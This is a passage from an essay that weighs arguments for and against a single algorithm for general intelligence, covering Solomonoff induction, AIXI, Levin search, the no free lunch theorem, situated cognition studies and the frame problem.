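To predict the next bit after *x*, Solomonoff induction compares M(*x* followed by 0) with M(*x* followed by 1). Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101. A program that alternates forever might be 10 bits long, and one that alternates for ten digits and then prints only 1s might be 25. The shorter program starts with 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as much weight, so Solomonoff induction predicts that the alternation will continue. If it stops, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and the longer one counts for more in later predictions.

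This method makes few mistakes. Suppose that it always guesses the bit predicted by the programs with more total weight, and that a 50-bit program generates the sequence. Whenever the guess is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight belonged to programs that are now ruled out. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after *e* mistakes at most 2⁻ᵉ remains. The program that generates the sequence is never ruled out, and its weight is 2⁻⁵⁰, so the method can make at most 50 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

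The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. K depends on the choice of computer, called the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. A translator of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs, so changing machines adds at most a constant to K, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that prediction works with any choice. But the constant can be large, and a translator of a million bits could allow a million extra mistakes.

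### Universal intelligence, term by term

Solomonoff induction only predicts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure for agents that also act, and they gave it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their informal definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is:

*Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

- π is the agent. It takes in everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
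- μ is an environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, so it also determines what counts as success.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight.

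The sum Υ is the agent's universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter could not have weighted all environments equally, as the no free lunch theorem does with problems, because E is infinite and has no uniform distribution. They gave more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. The designers of an intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, and expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Test designers mark 58 as wrong, so they too assume that simpler patterns are more likely.

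Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a low score on this measure. If chess takes 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the score. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards after which observations, usually repeats the best one, and sometimes tries another at random. If this learner earns an extra 0.5 in a single environment of 10 bits, its score rises by about 0.0005, far more than chess could add.

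Extending the crude learner produces better agents. In one example, an agent at a playground can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times what resting would earn on that turn. A learner that looks only one step ahead mostly stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs.

Goldfeder and colleagues call this definition infeasible because no finite system could do well across such a vast range of environments. But a measure can be useful even if no system gets the top score, since it can still score weaker systems, such as the crude learner, which does badly in most environments.

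### AIXI and the cost of a perfect agent

The agent at the top of the scale is AIXI, which Hutter had defined a few years earlier. It chooses each action like this:

1. Take every computable environment and give it the starting weight 2^(−K).
2. Multiply each weight by the probability that the environment would have produced the history so far.
3. For each possible plan, work out the expected future reward, averaged over all the environments by weight.
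4. Take the first action of the best plan, observe the result, and start again.

AIXI is a general learning procedure that fits in a few lines, so it meets claim (c) except for speed. However, no computer can run it. Confirming a value of K requires knowing whether any shorter program produces the same output. Some of those programs run for a very long time and others never stop, and no general method can tell them apart. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were computable, working out the expected rewards would be infeasible in practice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure, too, as a theoretical definition that nobody can apply directly to real agents.

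In 1973, Leonid Levin described a general method that can run on a computer. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The method, called Levin search, runs all programs side by side and gives a program of *L* bits a share of 2⁻ᴸ of the computing time. In practice it works in rounds, and in round *n* it runs each program of length *L* up to *n* bits for 2^(n − L) steps and checks the output. If some program of *L* bits finds and checks the answer in *t* steps, Levin search finds the answer in roughly 2ᴸ × *t* steps.

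The factor 2ᴸ is called a constant because it doesn't grow with the size of the problem. On large enough problems, Levin search is therefore as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant factor, even if nobody has thought of that program. In theory, this looks very much like a single algorithm for solving problems.

The constant factor makes Levin search impractical. For a program of 50 bits, which is only about six typed characters, the factor is 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion. If the program itself takes one second to run, Levin search takes about 36 million years, or 36 years on a million computers. Each further character multiplies the time by 256.

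Levin's idea of counting running time has been more useful in measurement. His version of complexity is computable because it adds the logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test uses this measure to grade sequence puzzles like those in IQ tests. "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. People's results were intuitively reasonable, but Legg and Hutter object that the test never requires the person or machine taking it to act on an environment.

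### The choice of reference machine

For Solomonoff induction, changing the reference machine changes the error bounds by at most a constant. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no similar guarantee, and they describe their results as "entirely negative".

They construct what they call a dogmatic prior. It is built around any fixed way of behaving, such as doing nothing, and a trap environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. With a suitable choice of reference machine, the program for this trap is extremely short, so AIXI starts out almost certain that it is in the trap. The prior still counts as universal because every other environment keeps some weight.

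Suppose the trap has 100 times the weight of everything else combined, and an agent's value in any environment lies between 0 and 1. Acting is then worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, because it has value only if the trap isn't real. If AIXI's expected value from doing nothing is even 0.01, it will do nothing. It will also never get evidence against the trap, because the trap looks like an ordinary environment to an agent that does nothing.

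A predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed, just as a coin lands whether or not anyone bets on it. An agent finds out only about the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter give an example in which AIXI earns a reward for each correct prediction but has a dogmatic prior in favour of a policy that gets only every third bit right. It does worse than guessing at random. (If it cared only about the very next reward, it would do well, since no threat about the future could affect it.)

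The choice of reference machine can also distort the measure of universal intelligence. With an unlucky choice, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

Rigged machines are hard to rule out. Leike and Hutter call their own examples unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring short translators between machines doesn't help much. In the example with the trap, a translator of about 7 bits is enough to run the ordinary machine on the rigged one. A translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured behaviour, but "do nothing" is easy to describe. A rule about translators also needs a standard machine to compare with, which someone still has to choose.

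More exploration is a better remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. Such an agent will sometimes test whether the trap exists. But exploration can also do harm. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which approaches the best possible average performance whatever the reference machine, but only by taking actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward.

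This is a serious problem for (d), the claim that a single number can rank agents. To rank agents by universal intelligence, someone must first pick a reference machine, and to rank them by Chollet's 2019 measure, someone must first pick a range of tasks. The result supports the middle form of the contextual claim, that ability is relative to a class of environments and their weights. It doesn't support the strong form, because the learning procedure is still a property of the agent.

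### Whether real problems share a structure

Wolpert and Macready challenged researchers to say what structure real problems have. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) answer that real data have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks favour the same kind of simple patterns.

Almost all possible data are too disordered to compress. At most about one bit string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more, however long the strings are. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data are like this by trying to compress the labels in real datasets, such as the category of each picture in a collection. They trained a network to predict the labels, then counted the bits needed to store a compressed copy of the network plus corrections for its errors. For most of the data tables they tried,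 and for two standard sets of pictures, the total was well below the size of the raw labels, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random.

The most striking experiment by Goldblum and colleagues used networks designed for pictures, which have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. The arrangement of the pixels meant nothing, so the assumption was wrong. The networks still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of what they had learned accounted for most of their success.

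The researchers also tested the language model GPT-3. They generated number sequences from small arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + *i*) × *i*, and measured the probability the model gave each one. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got more complex, much as in Solomonoff's prior, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did. GPT-3 might have learned this preference from human writing, but untrained versions of the earlier model GPT-2, with random settings, also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

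These results are good evidence that a single inductive bias can be useful in very different domains. However, people collect and publish datasets when they expect to find something in them, so the sample leans towards problems with learnable patterns. One reply is that those are also the problems for which anyone wants a learner. A network designed for pictures may also predict airline delays well and still do worse than a method designed for tables. Finally, Goldblum and colleagues defined "simple" using formulas from ordinary arithmetic, so they too had to choose a language in which to measure simplicity.

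A defender of the contextual view could say that a human expert still has to pick the right method for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues answer that a program could pick it by cross-validation, which means testing each method on examples held back from training. Even with 100 million candidate methods and 20,000 held-back examples, there is a 99% probability that the chosen method's error on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back ones.

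According to Finadium's *"No Free Lunch" algos*, a trade site's summary of one of Wolpert's papers, he argues that without some assumption about which problems are likely, cross-validation works no better than choosing the method with the *worst* results in the trial. Both claims can be true. In a world without patterns, all 100 million methods would get about half of their yes-or-no answers right in the trial and about half right afterwards. The trial would predict later performance accurately, but no method would be better than another. The calculation of Goldblum and colleagues is useful only because some methods do much better than chance on data from the real world.

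Goldblum and colleagues also don't think that any existing network learns everything. Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, use a fixed amount of computation on each input, so they can't carry out some simple algorithms. The paper cites studies in which transformers failed at simple recursive problems, which contain smaller versions of themselves, or learned shortcuts that didn't work on new cases.

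### What follows for one learning procedure

Claim (b) is that one learning procedure acquires all of an agent's skills. The no free lunch theorem can't refute it, because almost all the problems the theorem averages over are ones no agent will meet. But mathematics can't establish (b) either. Solomonoff induction shows that one procedure could in principle learn any computable pattern, but a collection of separate specialists could acquire the same skills. Finding out which of these describes a human brain or a particular AI system requires studying it.

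Claim (c) requires a procedure that is short enough to discover and fast enough to use. AIXI and Levin search are both short, but AIXI can't be run and Levin search is hopelessly slow. Planning is so hard in the worst case that it is very doubtful any short, fast procedure could handle arbitrary environments. But no theorem discussed here rules out a short, fast procedure that handles the problems of the actual world.

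Goldblum and colleagues point out that the code for a nearly state-of-the-art vision network can fit into 280 characters, which gives (c) some support. At eight bits a character, Levin search would take 2²²⁴⁰ times as long to find the program as the program takes to run, yet researchers found it by building on earlier designs. So people can discover some short procedures that blind search would take far too long to reach. But the code is short partly because it calls on PyTorch, a large library that other people wrote, and it doesn't include the pictures that the network has to learn from. It is also only for vision, and nobody has yet shown that an equally short procedure could learn the rest of an agent's skills.

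## Intelligence as interaction with the surroundings

The third step of Chollet's 2017 argument was that an agent, its body, its surroundings and its culture produce intelligent behaviour together. Much of the evidence for this comes from situated cognition, a research tradition that explains thinking by an agent's ongoing interaction with its physical and social setting. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers in this tradition studied street vendors, photocopier users, video game players and robots. They made a good case that agents rely on their surroundings for some of what earlier theories had attributed to internal mental processes. The studies give little support to the further conclusion that there is no general procedure.

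### Arithmetic at the market stall

Nunes, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the streets and in schools*, tested five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil, aged 9 to 15. The researchers first acted as customers, asking what several coconuts would cost or how much change was due. About a week later, they gave each child a formal pencil-and-paper test with the same numbers. Some problems were bare arithmetic, and others were word problems about buying and selling.

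| How the child met the sum | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| From a customer at the stall | 98% |
| As a story in the test | 74% |
| As bare arithmetic in the test | 37% |

One child had to price four coconuts at 35 each. The child started from the price of three, 105, added 30 to get 135, then added 5 and said 140. In the test, the same child worked out 35 × 4 by the school method. Four times 5 is 20, so the child wrote 0 and carried the 2, but then added the 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4, and got 200.

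With only five children, the exact percentages don't mean much. The stall and the test also differed in several ways, including the place, the wording and the method the children used. But the children answered both kinds of test question in the same place with the same examiner, and they still did twice as well on the story questions. So the wording probably mattered, as well as test nerves.

The child with the coconuts had two procedures for the same sum, and the setting affected which one the child used. Adding in convenient groups is as much an algorithm as long multiplication, and this child was better at it. The result is therefore hard to use as evidence that arithmetic skill lacks a procedure, and is better evidence that a test can miss a skill someone has.

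Such skills can transfer to other settings. *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India* reports that many working children could also price hypothetical sales of goods they did not sell. In *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, Saxe (1988) found that Brazilian children who sold sweets used some street methods on school problems, and that those who had been to school used a few school methods in the street. These findings would be unexpected if each skill existed only in its original setting. But the transfer was partial, which would be surprising if schooling simply activated a general arithmetic ability.

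### The photocopier that lost its users

In school arithmetic, a child follows written steps. In the early 1980s, many AI researchers thought nearly all purposeful action worked this way. An agent first made a plan, which listed steps and the conditions for each, and then carried it out. This idea owed a lot to the General Problem Solver. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) examined a machine built on the same idea, a photocopier at Xerox whose "expert help system" displayed instructions on a screen.

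The user told the help system what they wanted to copy, and the system selected a plan for that job. It first checked whether the conditions for the plan's last step were met. If one was not, it went back to the step that would meet it and displayed that step's instruction. This worked well in simple cases. For example, when two users repeated a job with their document still on the glass, the machine skipped the instructions for placing it and went straight to "Start".

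Suchman videotaped first-time users of the machine. Some worked in pairs, which was useful because partners tell each other what they think is going on. She set out each episode in four columns: the users' actions that the machine could not detect, the actions it could detect, what it displayed, and the designer's reason for the display.

In one episode, the screen told two users to slide the "document cover" to the left. They instead shut a much larger part, the whole unit used to copy bound documents, thinking it was the cover. The machine detected only that the unit was shut. Since copying a bound document requires the unit to be open, it displayed the earlier instruction for opening it. The users took the change of screen as a sign that they had done the last step correctly, although one of them remarked that she hadn't slid anything firmly to the left and had "just banged it down". Several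 pairs got caught in this loop.

Another user wanted four copies of a document with several pages. On older copiers people had to copy one page at a time, so she loaded only the first page. The machine printed four copies of it, which was correct for a one-page document. She then replaced page one with page two. The machine needed an empty tray before it could continue, so it displayed an instruction to remove the original. She thought she had already done this when she took out page one, and she waited for the machine to continue.

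Suchman concluded that a plan is more like a map than a mechanism that produces the action. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it. An instruction such as "place all of your originals in the tray" likewise relies on the user to know which papers are hers and how many there are. The designers relied on users' ability to fill in such details but had not given the machine a similar ability.

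These close readings of selected episodes locate the source of the trouble very precisely, but they don't show how often such trouble occurred. One could reply that the copier needed better sensors, or one more question about the number of pages. Suchman accepted that a designer could add a test for a particular misunderstanding, but said this didn't affect her basic point, since she had learned of the user's intention from what the user said. Still, her evidence concerns a program that had almost no access to the situation. A program with a camera, a microphone and some grasp of speech would have access to much of her first column, and the study doesn't show what such a program could do.

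### Turning Tetris pieces in order to think

In Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall down a screen, and the player turns them and moves them sideways to fill complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded players' keystrokes and compared them with the predictions of a standard theory of skill, which they had built into a program called RoboTetris. The program registers the image, describes the shape, chooses a place for it, and only then works out the key presses to get it there.

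A player who worked like this would never turn a piece more than necessary. A shape with four orientations would need zero, one, two or three turns equally often, an average of 1.5. People turned their pieces more than that. Sometimes they started turning within a tenth of a second after a piece appeared, before all of it was on the screen and long before they could have decided where to put it.

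Kirsh and Maglio propose that some moves help the player think. They call a move *pragmatic* if its main function is to bring the player physically closer to the goal, and *epistemic* if its main function is to make the player's mental work quicker, easier or more reliable. Counting on paper is a familiar epistemic action, but such actions are more surprising in a game where players have hardly any time.

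The best evidence comes from two habits, one of which is turning a piece before it is fully visible. At medium speed a piece takes up to half a second to emerge from the top of the screen, and turning it early reveals its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players were more likely to do this when the visible part fitted more than one shape and the column where it appeared didn't identify which. When the column did identify the shape, they turned the piece no more often than they turned unambiguous ones. They were evidently using the column as a clue, though none of them reported noticing that different shapes start in different columns.

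The other, rarer habit was to run the piece to the side wall and back before dropping it, apparently to count off the columns. Players did this in about 1% of drops. It can't be a step towards the goal, since the piece ends up where it began. Experts dropped pieces from about 16 squares up on average, but from about 20 when they had made this check. A check would be most useful on long drops, because the column is easier to misjudge from higher up.

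A third claim, that turning a piece physically is faster than imagining the turn, is often repeated but has weaker support. Kirsh and Maglio say that a key press turns a piece by 90 degrees in as little as 100 milliseconds, while imagining the turn takes 800 to 1,200. The second figure comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes matched, and it seems to include the time taken to recognise the shapes and answer. The scale of their graph runs only from 0.6 to 1.3 seconds for angles from 0 to 180 degrees, so if the times rise steadily, as they report, a quarter turn added at most about a third of a second. Kirsh and Maglio allow 200 milliseconds for choosing the key, which brings the physical turn to about 300. The time difference may therefore be small, although a physical turn would still spare the player the effort of holding an image in mind.

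Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, found that as people learned the game, they got faster but undid a larger share of their moves. If the extra moves were just mistakes, one would expect that share to fall. But both papers infer the purpose of moves from keystrokes, and a more direct test would be to prevent the extra turns and see whether players got worse. Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, objects that epistemic and pragmatic actions overlap too much to be separate types, since a turn can reveal a shape and bring it closer to its final position at the same time. Kirsh and Maglio accept that one action can do both, and their argument needs only some cases, like the trip to the wall, in which the epistemic function is clear.

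If they are right, the theory that thinking finishes before acting starts is wrong even for a simple game. They replaced it with another model of information processing. In one version, the player identifies a piece by checking small areas of the image in a fixed order, which can take three checks. If the procedure can also include rotating the piece between checks, two checks are always enough. The key press that rotates the piece is then a step in the procedure, much like looking something up in memory.

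### Machines that improvise

Two groups at MIT tried to build machines on similar principles. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that could carry out complex activity "without requiring explicit models of the world". The program played Pengo, a video game in which bees chase the player's penguin through a maze of ice blocks. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block into it.

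A planner in the older style would give every block and bee a name and a position, then search for a sequence of moves that ends with a dead bee. The bees keep moving, so the plan would often be out of date before the program had finished it. Pengi picked things out by their role at the moment, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I could kick at it". An attack went roughly like this:

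1. Find a nearby bee and mark it.
2. Look for a block that lines up with the bee.
3. If the penguin is not yet behind that block, move towards the spot behind it.
4. If it is behind the block, kick.
5. If a bee comes too close, run away instead.

Pengi repeated checks of this kind at every moment of the game and stored no sequence of future moves. If the bee moved out of line while the penguin was still walking, a planner would have to repair its plan. In Pengi, a different block would count as "the block I could kick at it" on the next round of checks, and the penguin would head there, which would look to an observer like a change of plan.

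The game made Pengi's task easier. The screen showed the whole maze from above, so Pengi rarely needed to remember anything out of sight, and it got its information from the game's own data rather than from a camera. The critic Matthew Ginsberg raised the more general problem that a program with a ready response for every situation may need an enormous number of responses. With 30 yes-or-no facts about the surroundings there are about a billion possible situations, and each further fact doubles the number. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, partly by presenting a program with a similar design that solved a block-stacking puzzle Ginsberg had used as a challenge. The exchange resembles the dispute over the no free lunch theorem. Ginsberg's count is right for arbitrary rules about arbitrary situations, but a game like Pengo is regular enough for a few rules to cover most of it. The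 count would matter more in a domain where every combination of facts called for a different response.

Rodney Brooks did something similar with physical robots. He built up their control systems in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and worked on its own. His first such robot, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers:

- The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things. It treated every echo as a push away from the object, added the pushes together, and stopped the robot if something was directly ahead.
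- The middle layer made it wander by choosing a new random direction every ten seconds or so.
- The top layer looked for a distant open space and steered towards it, overriding the wandering.

Suppose someone steps in front of Allen as it heads for the far end of a corridor. The echoes from the person's legs get stronger, and the lowest layer pushes the robot to one side while the top layer keeps pulling it towards the end of the corridor. The sum of the push and the pull takes Allen around the person, although no part of the system contains a map, a description of a person or a plan for a detour. If the top layer broke down, the robot would go back to wandering safely.

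This was an advance on robots that stopped for long periods to update a model of the room, but the approach had limits. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks asked how many layers one could add before their interactions became too complex, and whether networks with fixed connections could learn. Engineers had to design each layer and tune it against the others. A robot that responds only to what its sensors currently detect also can't head for a charger two rooms away unless something in the room indicates the way. Maja Matarić, working in Brooks's laboratory, soon gave a robot called Toto a record of the landmarks it had passed and how they were connected, which is a kind of map. Commercial robots later gained maps too. The first Roomba vacuum cleaners, from a company Brooks co-founded, covered a floor by bouncing around partly at random. In 2015 the company introduced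 a model that used a camera to build a map, so that it could clean in rows and resume where it had left off.

The surroundings can replace an internal model as long as the relevant facts are in view or easy to bring into view. Agre thought that the visible structure of behaviour emerges from continual interaction with the environment, but that people also make and use plans in the ordinary sense.

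### Otto's notebook

So far we have treated the surroundings as something thinking depends on. Some philosophers go further and hold that the surroundings can be part of thinking. The two claims differ because a thing can depend on something that isn't part of it. A fire may depend on the person who struck the match, but that person isn't part of the fire. The fire also depends on the oxygen in the room, which is part of it because burning is a reaction with oxygen.

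*The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, uses the Tetris study as one of its first examples and then describes two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because his notebook plays the same role as her memory. He always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote the entry because he accepted it at the time. If a process with this role would count as memory when it happens in the head, they see no reason it shouldn't count when it involves paper.

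Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa answer that this confuses coupling with constitution. The temperature of a room makes the metal strip in its thermostat bend, and the two constantly affect each other, but the bending happens only in the strip. Similarly, Otto's constant use of the notebook shows that his thinking is *coupled* to it, but we would need a further reason to say that his thinking takes place partly *in* it. They also think a notebook is the wrong kind of thing to be part of his thinking, because marks on paper have only the meaning people give them, and a notebook lacks features of human memory such as better recall for the first and last items on a list.

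The objection defeats arguments that rely on coupling alone. Clark and Chalmers also rely on the similar roles of notebook and memory, so it doesn't refute them by itself. How similar the roles have to be is still disputed, and neither a loose nor a strict standard is obviously right. The notebook qualifies as memory if remembering means storing information and using it to guide action. It doesn't qualify if remembering means doing this the way human brains do, with the same pattern of errors, but then an intelligent alien's memory might not qualify either.

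The question about algorithms doesn't depend on where the mind's boundary lies. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto and his notebook form a single system that remembers, this system still follows a procedure, which is to look up the address, trust it and walk there. Enlarging the boundary only changes where the procedure runs.

### From interaction to "no algorithm"

The argument that there is no algorithm for intelligence must assume, roughly, that no procedure in an agent can account for behaviour that the agent and its surroundings produce together. Pengi is a counterexample to the simplest version of this assumption. Its behaviour came from interaction throughout, but it was also a computer program that Agre and Chapman wrote, and a copy on another computer would play the same way.

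The agents in Legg and Hutter's measure are procedures of this kind. Each is a policy, a rule that chooses the next action from the whole history so far. An agent can follow a policy without making a plan, keeping a map or finishing its thinking before it acts. A policy is interactive because its inputs depend on what the world does, and it is algorithmic if a computer could compute the rule.

Some long-known algorithms use the surroundings as memory. A walker can get out of a maze by marking each passage on the way through, preferring passages with no marks, and never taking one that has two. With a few more rules about when to turn back, this works in any finite maze that has a reachable exit, and the walker doesn't have to remember the route. The marks on the floor serve as the memory, so the procedure, though explicit, works only if the floor keeps them.

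*Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) presents formal tools for describing how the conventions that agents maintain in their surroundings make activity computationally simpler. For example, a cook who always puts the seasoned steaks on the left of the grill doesn't need to remember which ones are seasoned. Agre and Horswill applied the tools to a simulated cook and found that versions of the program that looked very different had the same underlying control structure. The versions differed in how they used the positions and states of objects to keep track of the task. Comparing only the programs' code would have missed what they had in common.

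This suggests that interaction can even count in favour of claim (c), that the procedure is short enough to discover. Herbert Simon, one of the makers of the General Problem Solver, gave the example of an ant crossing a beach. Its path has many turns, but most of them come from the pebbles and ripples in the sand, and the ant itself may be following very simple rules. If the surroundings account for much of the complexity in behaviour, the agent's own procedure needs to account for less of it. Simon applied the same idea to people, which is more speculative, since human surroundings include many things, such as books and machinery, that take a lot of learning to use.

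A stronger argument for the contextual view is Bruiger's point that a baseball pitcher and a pitching machine do "the same" thing only under a description that leaves out most of what the pitcher does. A program can therefore match our description of a behaviour without matching the behaviour itself, because the description is incomplete. This is a fair reason not to assume that a program works as a person does. But someone who wants to build general intelligence needs a procedure that learns and does a wide range of things. That procedure may differ from the human one in every detail that doesn't affect the result, though which details those are is an empirical question.

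The newsletter desystemize makes another argument, drawing on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. A system that learns from a dataset is relying on people who already decided what to record, and much of intelligence consists in making such decisions. In a game of Go, every point on the board is empty, black or white, but nobody has divided up a friend's mood in this way. The Tetris players and the users of the photocopier both had to find out which features mattered, and GPS relied on programmers to supply them. The post infers that an AI system would have to run real experiments in order to become more intelligent, so that its progress would take place "in experimental time, not computer time". That is a reason to expect limits on speed, at least where experiments are slow. It isn't a reason to think that no procedure could choose what to record and which experiments to run, and the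 post itself accepts that superintelligent AI is possible. (Some philosophers do argue that no procedure can judge what is relevant, or that interaction goes beyond anything a computer can do, but these claims need arguments of their own.)

### What the procedure leaves open

The studies do refute one version of the single-algorithm view, which holds that we can tell how well an agent will do from a description of its procedure alone. Which of two procedures works better can depend on the maze. If all the walls connect to the outer one and a caretaker sweeps the floor every few minutes, a walker who follows the simpler rule of always keeping one hand on the wall gets out, while the walker who marks the floor may wander for a long time. If some walls are free-standing and there is no caretaker, the walker who marks the floor gets out, while the one who follows the wall may circle the same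 block forever.

The reversal supports the middle form of the contextual view, that ability is relative to a class of environments, and counts against (d), a single ranking. This can matter a lot in practice. The Recife vendors would have looked almost incompetent to anyone who saw them do only bare arithmetic problems. A designer who judged the photocopier's help system by its plans alone would have expected it to work.

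These studies provide almost no evidence on (b), that one learning procedure acquires all of an agent's skills, because they mostly looked at people and machines using skills they already had. The engineers behind Pengi and Allen wrote the skills themselves, so those machines are closer to DENDRAL than to a general learner. The vendors did learn their arithmetic, and some learned one form from customers and another from teachers. One would expect this equally from a single learning procedure in two different environments or from two separate procedures.

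## Whether judging relevance can be reduced to a procedure

Some philosophers and biologists argue that no algorithm could be intelligent in an open world, one where nobody has settled in advance what might matter. If they are right, even an ideal learning program with unlimited computing power would fail. Their argument grew out of the frame problem, a technical difficulty in 1960s AI.

### The robot and the bomb

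In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to use logic to describe the effects of actions. Suppose a program has two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. It paints a red chair blue and moves it to the garden. It can prove that the chair is in the garden, but not that the chair is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a chair changes its colour. A programmer can add a rule that excludes this, but almost every pairing of an action with a property needs one. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, the program would need nearly 100,000 of these rules.

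Logicians later found ways to state, as a general rule, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls this narrow problem "more-or-less solved". Meanwhile, philosophers had given the name "frame problem" to a broader problem, which Daniel Dennett illustrates with three robots in *Cognitive Wheels*.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it doesn't work out that the bomb will come along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their last model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding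 thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

R2D1 fails because checking every fact for relevance is a huge task. Fast lookup doesn't help much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but something must first determine that those are the words to look for.

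Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original puzzle. That is a fair complaint about the name, but the broader problem is real. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to what is relevant in context. Brains are presumably non-magical, and Dennett says the problem is everyone's, not just AI's. So the frame problem alone can't show that machines are worse off than people.

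### Dreyfus on the background

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computer programs *are* worse off than people. Candles mean one thing at a birthday party and another in a power cut. A program could have rules for each situation, but it would first have to recognise which situation it was in. To do that, it would need to know which features to look at, and that depends on a wider context. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts". Adding a master rule only adds another level, because there is no "frame of all frames", as Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* summarises his view. He thought people avoid the regress because they already have a background of skills and familiarity with how things behave. In his view, this background can't be written down as rules, because applying the rules would take more background.

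This is a strong objection to programs like the General Problem Solver, whose programmers had to write down which differences mattered. But the regress has to stop in people too. If it stops because experience has shaped how their brains respond, experience might also shape how a machine responds.

Dreyfus came close to accepting this. He thought Brooks's robots avoided the frame problem rather than solving it, because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. But he admired the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of the brain, in which past experience leaves a set of stable patterns of activity and a new stimulus moves the brain into one of them. A computer can approximate such a system, so Dreyfus's argument counts against applying explicit rules to explicit facts, not against algorithms in general.

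Nobody has to write rules of relevance for a neural network. Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "Ann put the cup on the tray and took the tray to the garden, so the cup is in the". Training has adjusted the model's connections so that the words about the tray affect its answer, and it doesn't have to list the facts it ignores. How well this works outside familiar cases is an empirical question. A chatbot will probably notice the bomb on Dennett's wagon, but it may have learned the story, which has been in print since 1984.

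### The uses of an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, aim at all algorithms, including those that learn. They rely on the idea of an affordance, an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to an agent with goals. A step, for example, affords climbing. In outline, they argue:

1. A general intelligence must be able to find and exploit new affordances, such as new uses for an object.
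2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, and one use doesn't follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions within a fixed "ontology", the stock of objects, properties and relations it starts with.
4. So an algorithm can't find a use that wasn't already at least implicit in its ontology.
5. So no algorithm can be a general intelligence.

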